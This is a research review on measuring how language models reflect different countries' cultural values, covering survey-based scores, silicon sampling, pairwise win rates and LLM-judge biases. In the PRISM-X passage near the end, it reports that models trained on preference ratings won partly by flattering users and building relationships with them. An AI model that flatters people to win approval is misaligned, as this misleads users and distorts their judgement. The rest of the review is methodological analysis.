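Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models on Hofstede's 24 questions, first with no country named and then with each of six countries named. Each model answered the questionnaire fifty times per condition. The researchers calculated its scores on the six dimensions and added up the distances from each country's real scores. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, or from about 29 to 22 points per dimension. This is a 24% fall, though the paper gives 31%, which is the fall divided by the later figure. Llama 3.1's scores moved further from the named country's in five of six cases.

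The results also varied by country.

| Country named | Change in the eight models' total distance from it |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

When told to answer for France, all eight models gave answers closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown see this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West.

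Their scoring method makes results for single countries less certain than they look. Hofstede's formula for individualism, for example, is

$$\text{Individualism} = 35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + C$$

where $m_4$ is the average answer to question 4, and so on. Luther and Brown chose the constant $C$ to put the midpoint of all the models' scores at 50, so a model's distance from France depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose a country's real score is 80, and naming it moves a model from 40 to 60. The distance halves, from 40 to 20. If a different set of models raised $C$ by 30, the same answers would give scores of 70 and 90, and the distance would be 10 both times. The improvement would disappear.

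The Inglehart–Welzel map avoids this problem because its axes come from human survey data and stay fixed. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used the map to show that OpenAI's models sat near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming a country in the prompt could reproduce real cultural differences. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models with three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that began "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name, and one that a program had optimised.

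A second language model proposed rewordings of the instruction to optimise the prompt. The program scored each rewording by how far the resulting answers fell from the real countries on the map, and kept the best. It tuned the instruction on 80% of the countries and the researchers tested the result on the other 20%, rotating the groups five times. The table gives average distances on the map for the most successful version of the optimiser.

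| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country in the prompt helped all five models, and optimising the prompt's wording helped four of them further. The gains from optimisation depended on which model proposed the rewordings. When a very small model proposed them, Gemma's distance was 2.18, worse than with the hand-written prompt.

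The first column was bound to be high, because a single set of default answers can't be close to every country. Most of the gain therefore comes from countries far from the default. In one set of results, which includes countries used for tuning, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. The map also reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so it can place a model close to Jordan even when few Jordanians would give the model's answers. Models did worse on Khan and colleagues' steering test, which compared answers on 180 separate questions, even with an optimised prompt.

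### Whether the language of the question helps

Researchers can separate the effects of language and country by testing each combination of the two. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown asked six models Hofstede's questions in English and in Simplified Chinese, naming the United States, China or no country in each language. Dividing their totals by the six models and six dimensions gives these average distances.

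| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| English, that country named | 19.0 | 26.3 |
| Chinese, no country | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| Chinese, that country named | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Asking in Chinese brought the models 5.7 points closer to China, and naming China in an English prompt brought them 11.2 points closer. Doing both brought them 8.1 points closer, less than naming China in English alone. Individual models differed a great deal. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when asked in Chinese with no country named, while both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States in all six conditions, although a Chinese company built them.

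This study has the same adjustable constant as the other one, but a larger study with more languages found a similar pattern. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. Asking a model to answer from a named cultural perspective improved the match with people's answers more than asking in the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English. The models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

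Japan's place on that list is surprising, since in *The American Ghost in the Machine* it was one of the two countries furthest from the models' default answers. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, which would bring them closer to any country whose average answers are near the middle of the scale.

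Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used language as the only cue, because users seldom state their nationality. They asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on a topic. They used GPT-3.5 to label each invented reply as for or against, then compared the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. For this comparison they used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the topics fall in the same order in the model's replies and the survey.

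When asked in English, all six models were closer to American values than to those of English-speaking countries as a whole. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American than to Dutch values, and in Danish, three were closer to American than to Danish values. In Portuguese, none was closer to American values than to those of Portugal and Brazil. Greater skill in a language did not reliably improve the match with its speakers' values. Gemma models that were more proficient in a language matched better in all four languages, but more proficient OpenAI models matched better only in English and matched worse in Dutch.

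The best predictor of a good match was self-consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers repeated a topic. This result is partly a matter of arithmetic, because random variation lowers any correlation. If a model's scores correlate with themselves at $r_M$ on repetition, and the human scores do so at $r_H$, the highest correlation to expect between the two is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_M \, r_H}$$

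With values of 0.36 and 0.81, the maximum is 0.54, even if the model's underlying pattern of opinion is exactly right. Rystrøm and colleagues' highest match scores were around 0.4, and some of the shortfall probably comes from noise rather than foreign values.

These studies all found that changing the language changes the answers, as did Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*. Those that compared the two methods found that naming a country usually has more effect. They disagree about whether using a language moves a model towards the people who speak it, partly because they tested different things. Durmus and colleagues tested whether the answers became closer to the speakers' than to anyone else's, while Luther and Brown tested whether they became closer to the speakers' than before. The Chinese prompt with no country passes only Luther and Brown's test, because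 it moved the models closer to China but left them closer still to the United States. Rystrøm and colleagues' Portuguese result can't be used for either test, because it compares two sets of values within one language. The same models might have been just as close to Brazil and Portugal when asked in English.

More recent evidence suggests that many of the shifts have little to do with speakers' values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how a model's neutral point on political topics changes with the language. On public transport, the gap between two languages was 1.2 units and ran in the same direction for all 11 models, but on other topics the gap between the same languages shrank or reversed. The neutral points did not correlate significantly with speakers' values on any of the 11 topics that the researchers could compare with the World Values Survey. The test could have missed a real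 link, though, because with only 16 languages a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and correcting for 11 topics raises that threshold.

### Matching a country's average and matching its people

Some researchers describe a person to the model by age, education and income as well as country, and ask it to answer as that person. Simulating survey respondents this way is called silicon sampling, and its supporters see it as a cheap substitute for fieldwork. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested it on the same wave of the European Social Survey that the Ghent study used. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 42 questions in place of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries.

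For each question, Wang measured two correlations that many studies do not separate. One compares the 30 simulated country averages with the real averages, and the other compares simulated and real answers person by person within a country. If a model answered 7 for every Swede and 4 for every Bulgarian on a question about trust, and these were the true averages, the first correlation would be perfect even though the answers would not distinguish more trusting Swedes from less trusting ones.

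Almost all the success at the country level came from the country's name. With only age, birth year and gender in the prompt, Qwen's median correlation with the real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone gave the same result. A full profile of 20 facts, including income, education and political orientation, gave 0.44.

Within countries, the typical correlation between a simulated person and the real one was never above 0.028, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, or about 4%. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the survey's real answers, but its result shows that the profiles contained some information the models did not use.

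Wang also gave every respondent a wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On questions whose scale ran in the expected direction, the correlation with the respondents' real countries fell to 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country. The models therefore reacted to the particular country named, not just to the presence of a name. The experiment does not show whether they drew on survey results, things people write about the country, or stereotypes.

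Part of the failure came from the answer scale. Most prompts gave a range such as 1 to 5 without saying which end meant agreement, and Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Naming the ends of the scale removed most of these reversals. In a test of 22 questions, it also raised the typical correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below what the regression achieved.

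Wang estimated the country averages better with a much simpler method, averaging the real answers from each country's neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gave a typical error of 0.056, compared with 0.180 for Qwen, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries would gain nothing from using these models to fill in a missing country.

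The prompts were in English and named no political parties, and the two models are small, so larger models may do better. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted group percentages accurately, which suggests that larger models would do better at the group level but isn't evidence about individuals. Age, gender and income leave out most of the reasons Swedes disagree with each other, and there is clearer evidence that giving models more information about each person helps. Wang cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which models given people's own interviews or survey answers reproduced those people's answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the people repeated their own two weeks later.

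### Testing for lost variety

A simulated group can have the right average and still be far too uniform. Suppose five people answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and their simulated counterparts answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Both groups average 5. The standard deviation is 2 for the people and 0.63 for the model, so

$$\text{Spread ratio} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of the people's answers}} = \frac{0.63}{2} \approx 0.32$$

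Wang decided in advance to accept ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. Qwen's were 0.57 to 0.61.

A spread ratio near 1 doesn't show that simulated people differ consistently, because a high temperature can produce the right spread at random. Running the simulation again shows whether the same simulated people give the same answers. In Wang's repeat run, 95% of the variation within countries was random. A spread ratio of 0.6 means that the model's answers had only 36% of the variance of real ones, so lasting differences between simulated people accounted for variance equal to roughly 2% of that among real people.

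Differences between countries need a separate check. Dividing the model's gap between two countries by the real gap gives a number above 1 if the model exaggerates the difference, between 0 and 1 if it understates it, and below 0 if it gets the order wrong. A real gap close to zero, as between Russians and Americans on unmarried sex, requires comparing the two gaps directly. A model that stereotypes can also understate differences between countries. When the prompt gave only age, gender and country, the spread of Qwen's country averages was 22% of the real spread, so the model made countries too similar to each other, as well as the people within them.

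For questions with unordered answers, researchers can test how well a model matches minority views. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Demographic Pluralism*, 2026) remove the most common human answer, rescale the remaining shares to add up to 1, and compare the model with people on the remaining answers. They also report separate results for questions on which no answer has more than 60% support. These make up 57% of the country–question pairs in the version of GlobalOpinionQA they used, so a model that gives only one answer per country will often misrepresent people.

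### A method built to restore the variety

Wu and colleagues at Amazon designed Demographic Pluralism to estimate a country's opinion distribution without training on survey answers. A language model first chooses which characteristics matter for a given question and country. Age and gender are always included, while education, religion and ethnicity are optional. The method then lists every combination of the chosen characteristics, uses public statistics to discard those with no members, and has a language model remove implausible ones. About 32 groups remain on average.

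For each group, a model writes a short biography and then up to three different opinions that such a person might hold. One group for a question about Germany's influence in the European Union consisted of Belgian Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education. The model invented a man called Pieter and gave him two views, that Germany has too much influence and that it has about the right amount. A model then answers the survey question once for each view, and the token probabilities give an opinion distribution. The method averages these first within each group and then across groups:

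$$D_g(a) = \frac{1}{V_g}\sum_{v} q_{gv}(a), \qquad \text{Estimate}(a) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} D_g(a)$$

Here $q_{gv}(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ for view $v$ in group $g$, $V_g$ is the number of views in that group, and $G$ is the number of groups.

Wu and colleagues compared Demographic Pluralism with direct prompting, which names only the country, and with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. They tested four open-weight models on 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, and on a subset about health and the environment. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower with Demographic Pluralism than with Modular Pluralism.

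Much of the gain on GlobalOpinionQA came from allowing people in the same group to disagree. When each group had only one view, Qwen 2.5's distance rose from 0.268 to 0.385, close to the 0.391 of direct prompting. Wu and colleagues also checked 79% of the groups against individual survey records and found that multiple views reduced the distance from real subgroups' answers by 30%. This makes it less likely that errors in different groups had cancelled out in the national figure. On the health questions, however, Mistral 7B did better with one view per group.

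Counting all groups equally worked better than weighting them by population. That is odd for a method meant to reproduce a population, and Wu and colleagues link it to larger errors for the larger groups. Some of the benefit may also come from simply spreading the answers out. In their example from Pakistan, people split 30%, 30%, 23% and 16% over four answers about putting the environment before growth. The distance from this split was 0.169 for direct prompting and 0.019 for Demographic Pluralism. A model that gave each answer 25% would have a distance of about 0.09, achieving about half the improvement without using any information about Pakistan.

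Wu and colleagues also grouped countries by resource level, using income, human development and status as an advanced economy. The table gives Mistral 7B's distances, where lower is better.

| Questions and method | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, direct prompting | 0.3249 | 0.3145 | 0.3367 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Modular Pluralism | 0.3379 | 0.3204 | 0.3268 |
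| GlobalOpinionQA, Demographic Pluralism | 0.2851 | 0.2840 | 0.2982 |
| Health and environment, Modular Pluralism | 0.3536 | 0.3509 | 0.3720 |
| Health and environment, Demographic Pluralism | 0.2966 | 0.3337 | 0.3593 |

Demographic Pluralism had the lowest distance at every level, but it helped low-resource countries least. On health and the environment, it improved on Modular Pluralism by 16.1% in high-resource countries and by 3.4% in low-resource ones, and the gap between the two groups grew from 0.018 to 0.063. The method needs good population statistics and a model that can generate realistic disagreements, and both may be scarcer for countries where surveys are also hardest to find.

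## Comparing responses in pairs and computing win rates by country

Researchers can compute match scores only for survey questions, which people rarely ask chatbots. People ask for help with things like a wedding speech or a quarrel with a parent, and no national survey records which reply they would want. Researchers can compute win rates for these requests by asking people in each country to choose between two responses. Their choices may reflect their values, but they also depend on the responses' length, tone and accuracy.

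### From choices to a win rate

A judge, either a person or a language model, reads two responses to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied 28 models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They sent each participant's messages to two anonymous models at once, so the user's messages were the same in both conversations. After at least three turns, participants picked a winner or called a tie.

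Researchers usually count a tie as half a win for each side. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $N$ comparisons,

$$\text{Win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

Suppose response A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, response B wins five and 65 are ties. A's win rate is 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win for both responses, but 86% if researchers drop the ties. Petrova and colleagues found the same share of ties, 65%, when participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, and 10% when they chose an overall winner. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a test of coding agents, also counts a "both bad" verdict as half a win for each side. In a comparison between countries, that rule would hide that one country's judges disliked all the responses.

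The interval around a win rate has to allow for repeated judgements by the same person. Someone who likes long responses will keep choosing them, so ten votes from one person carry less information than one vote each from ten people. If each person makes $m$ judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of judgements is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

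Suppose 100 people make ten judgements each and A's win rate is 60%. Treating the 1,000 judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of 57% to 63%. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 judgements provide only as much information as 357 independent ones, and the interval widens to 55% to 65%.

Researchers can get a similar correction by repeatedly resampling people, with all their votes, instead of single votes. They can also fit a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the chance that A wins while accounting for each person's and each prompt's tendency to favor one model. Prompts matter because a model may win by a wide margin on a few of them, and adding more judges does not make those prompts more typical.

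### Turning pairs into a ranking

With more than two models, a raw win rate depends partly on which opponents a model happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each model $a$ a single strength $\beta_a$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. The odds multiply, so the model predicts that A would beat C at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Averaged over their two opponents, A would win about 78% of the time, B 43% and C 29%.

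Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of responses, rates models on a scale borrowed from chess. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead therefore means winning only about 64% of the time. Close rankings can also be fragile, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top.

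Petrova and colleagues used a version of the model that predicts ties:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + \nu + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + \nu + e^{-\eta}}$$

Here $\nu$ is higher when people declare more ties, and $\eta$ is A's advantage over B for a particular judge. This advantage is the difference in the models' general strength plus adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The adjustments stay near zero unless the votes strongly support them, which prevents a small group from producing an extreme ranking by chance.

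Without such adjustments, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that one strength per language model fits all judges. For example, three countries with equal numbers of judges might rank models A, B and C differently. Everyone in the first prefers A to B and B to C, while the order is B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. When the votes are pooled, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 67% to 33%. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, which hides the disagreement between countries. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that votes from Chatbot Arena depart from the one-strength assumption when models give similar answers. Differences between voters are one possible cause, but the data cannot separate them from effects within a single vote.

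*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of models for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the global one was 0.04, no better than a random order would give. Some of this divergence is probably noise, because each user voted on few of the possible pairs of models. Elo ratings based on the same users' votes diverged much less.

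### What happens when researchers pool countries

Suppose 800 judges in country X and 200 in country Y each compare response A with response B once. In X, 80% prefer A. In Y, 30% do. Any overall win rate is a weighted average of the two,

$$\text{Overall win rate} = \sum_c w_c \, p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the win rate in country $c$ and the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. The table also assumes that X has 50 million inhabitants and Y has 150 million.

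| Weights | Win rate of A | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 70% | The people who took part in the study |
| Equal for each country | 55% | The average country |
| Population | 42.5% | The two populations taken together |
| Country Y only | 30% | People in Y |

The pooled figure of 70% is correct for this sample, but it depends on how many judges the researchers recruited in each country. With 200 judges in X and 800 in Y, it would have been 40%, even with the same preferences within each country. The equal-country average removes that dependence and suits a developer who wants each country to count equally. It still favours A, even though most people in Y prefer B. A developer choosing a response for users in Y needs the last row, whose 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%.

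Wu and Bodhwani note that this kind of weighting works only for groups that do not overlap. Countries usually do not, but age groups overlap with religions when researchers include both in the same sum. Petrova and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then weighting each set to match census data.

The study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in strength could move a model several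 places.

Rankings by country can exaggerate differences in the same way. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, Australian and British judges tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. Yet the gap between the strongest and weakest models was usually below 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means the strongest would beat the weakest at most 57% of the time. Countries with different top models may therefore still have similar preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures disagreement more directly, as the chance that two randomly drawn groups of voters favour different models in a pair.

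National leaderboards add a sampling problem. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government arena that publishes a weekly Bradley–Terry ranking. Its users opt in and write their own prompts, so the project presents the ranking as indicative only. A difference between that leaderboard and an American one could come from French preferences, the kind of French people who visit such a site, or the prompts they write.

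### PRISM and the problem of different prompts

PRISM was the first large attempt to link such preferences to detailed information about the people who held them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants described their values and background, then held up to six conversations with chatbots. They chose whether each conversation would be open-ended, about their values, or about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Researchers can convert these ratings into pairwise choices, but they can't recover the ratings from the choices alone.

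PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. PRISM also recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US to match the census, which left few participants for most other countries. Its data therefore cover 75 countries but are too sparse to compute a reliable win rate for every one.

Letting participants write their own prompts makes the conversations realistic but complicates comparisons between countries. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups were more likely than others to raise certain topics, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. If Brazilians asked more about family and Britons more about politics, a model that was good on family matters would win more often in Brazil even if everyone had the same preferences. Researchers can check for this by comparing countries within a topic or, better, by giving everyone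 the same prompts.

PRISM also shows that people disagree about how much a chatbot's values matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average. The average for matching their own values was 54, and ratings varied widely. People who care little about shared values will probably choose between responses on other grounds, even when the responses differ in outlook.

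### Why the candidates matter

The most serious limitation of pairwise data is that judges can choose only between the responses they are shown, and adding more judges or countries does not change that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both candidates are secular, a religious judge can only pick the better secular reply. That vote is recorded as a preference, and a model trained on it learns nothing about faith.

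To find out how common the problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, translated into the local language. Each prompt came with a default response from Llama 3.3 and three that the researchers had prepared, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a value dimension. For most prompts, that dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, traditional–secular or survival–self-expression.

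People's choices varied widely in all five countries. The English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they covered the scores of only 41% of people. The variation among people is partly noise, because each person's score on an axis comes from about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. This noise does not affect the finding that the models' responses were narrow. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one leaned towards survival values 30% of the time.

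Sampling more responses is an inefficient solution. If each response independently has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance that a set of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A value of 15% for four responses implies that $p$ is about 4%. Reaching 60% would take 23 responses per prompt, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional response. Using several models does not solve the problem when their responses all reflect the same outlook.

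Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name either value, so the model could already express them but rarely did by default.

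They then tested whether varied candidates make values easier to learn. They built three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from Llama 3.3. For each set, a GPT-4o judge chose whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional values. They trained Llama models on those choices and had the same judge compare the models' responses from before and after training. The fine-tuned models' win rates were close to 50% when they were trained on either of the first two sets, and about 70% to 90% when they were trained on the varied responses.

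Those percentages, from 70% to 90%, show how often the judge, GPT-4o, found that training had moved a model towards a chosen value, not how many Brazilians or Indians preferred the new models. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 86% of test pairs for traditional and secular values and 78% for survival and self-expression. Because it both labelled the training data and graded the results, the models may have learned some of its mistakes. That could inflate the win rates, but it can't easily explain the gap between the sets, since the same judge handled all of them.

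This work produced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary response. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which lets researchers compare countries without the topic problem that affects PRISM. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

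The median annotator made 67 comparisons. If comparisons by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, those 67 would give about as much information as nine independent ones. The precision of a country's win rate therefore depends much more on the number of annotators than on the number of comparisons (233,319 in total).

### Building preferences from surveys

Hiring annotators in dozens of countries is expensive. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PLURAL* by turning survey answers into pairs of responses. They started from a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They kept only questions about what people ought to do or value, and selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the population by age, sex and education. A language model then used each respondent's profile and answers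 to write an everyday dilemma, a response that fitted the answers and a plausible response that did not.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | 1,500 people's ratings | 3,603 people's choices | 2,000 people's survey answers |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% | None |
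| Candidate responses | Separate responses from 21 models | Deliberately varied | Written as contrasting pairs |

Nobody in PLURAL's survey saw the pairs, so the preferences are a language model's inferences. Agarwal and colleagues used a simple classifier to check how much of the original information the pairs kept. The classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% by chance. The pairs therefore differ consistently by country, although the classifier could also be picking up stereotyped details that the language model added.

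A separate Llama 3.1 8B model was trained for each of five countries, and human judges in India, Brazil and Japan tested three of them. Each judge saw ten pairs of responses and chose the response in each pair that was "more typical of values commonly held in" their country. The table gives the estimated probability that judges chose the response from the model trained on PLURAL, with an asterisk where it differs significantly from 0.5.

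| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 0.72* | 0.58 | 0.71* | 0.66* |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62* | 0.52 | not tested | 0.57 |

The interval matters for interpreting Brazil's win rate of 0.58. Forty Brazilians judged ten pairs each, and if those 400 judgements were independent, the win rate would be more than three standard errors above chance. The mixed-effects regression, which does not treat them as independent, found no significant difference.

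These win rates measure how typical of a country the judges found each response, not which response they preferred. An Indian who disagrees with most of the country could still recognise a typically Indian answer. The judges were mostly young and male. The researchers also chose the 36 test prompts on which automated scores for the two models differed most. This makes the differences easier to see but probably raises the win rates above what ordinary prompts would give.

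The country models were also much alike. On a separate set of cultural dimensions, the differences between them were about 18% as large as the differences between the countries. Using supervised fine-tuning instead of preference optimisation raised the figure to 30%. A model can therefore beat its original version in both India and Japan while giving Indians and Japanese nearly the same answers.

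### LLM judges and people from different countries

Researchers usually justify using an LLM judge with a single figure for its agreement with people, which doesn't show whether the judge agrees with some groups more than others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with two groups of human annotators who had assessed the same pairs. All three judges agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, so the agreement figure depended partly on whom the researchers hired.

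Agreement between LLM judges and human raters can also vary by culture. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked representatives of five African communities to rate AI-generated stories about their cultures, and compared their ratings with those of five LLM judges. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo and from 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa. For the AmaXhosa, no judge had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. Checking the judges only on the Luo stories would not have revealed this difference.

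In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared six LLM judges with five American and five Chinese annotators, who rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on questions with no correct answer. The annotators in each group agreed well with one another, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. On a five-point scale, the LLM judges' ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03.

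This does not mean that the judges had Chinese tastes. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators were also more generous than the other group on most of the disputed images. Judges from American companies showed the same pattern. In a pairwise comparison, generous scoring would affect both responses equally and mostly cancel out. But Lee and colleagues also found a lean that remained after they told the judges to answer as an American, and such a lean could change which response wins.

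*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLM judges and two reward models (models trained to score responses during post-training) on pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both. When the prompt contained nothing about the user, the judges systematically favoured secular and self-expressive responses, including ones that gave God, national pride and authority little importance. Such judges would tend to give higher win rates to models that answer in the same way, whichever country the users live in.

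Describing the user to a judge helps, but not reliably. With a full profile of a user's values and tastes, the best judge in *EVALUESTEER* chose the right response about 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when the prompt gave only the relevant facts. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found that the ratings of 23 open-weight judges were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Giving the judges a simple demographic label, by telling them to judge as a member of a minority group, tended to move their ratings away from that group's, most of all on offensiveness.

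Language is another source of error. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. Average agreement was low (a kappa of about 0.3), and lower still in languages with little training text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that reward models scored responses inconsistently across languages. Together, these results are good reason to doubt that an LLM judge is equally accurate everywhere. But most come from ratings of single texts or images, so they do not show how large the error in a country's win rate would be.

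### Position, length and style

LLM judges often favour a response because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first response 30% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise prefers A 80% of the time. A wins 86% of comparisons when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 71%, which gives neither response an advantage from its position but understates the 80% preference for A. If the bias is stronger in one country's language than in another's, the two countries' win rates will differ even when the underlying preference is the same. Researchers should report the win rate for each order, since the gap between them measures the bias.

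In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to compare four models without knowing which was which. They also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual choices much less reliably than people repeated their own, and they showed stronger position bias. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough to rank models overall but a poor source for one country's preferences.

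Style also affects which responses people prefer. In *PRISM-X*, participants preferred the two models trained on PRISM's ratings. Those models wrote longer responses, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them. Training a model on each person's own ratings worked only slightly better than training on everyone's ratings together, so most of the improvement came from qualities that people in many countries liked. A high win rate in Nigeria or Japan could come from those qualities and have little to do with Nigerian or Japanese values.

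Style may also be easier to judge. Petrova and colleagues found that 17% to 20% of verdicts on communication style were ties, compared with 32% to 39% on how well a model did the task and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. So in an ordinary conversation, most people see a difference in how two models write but not in their ethics.

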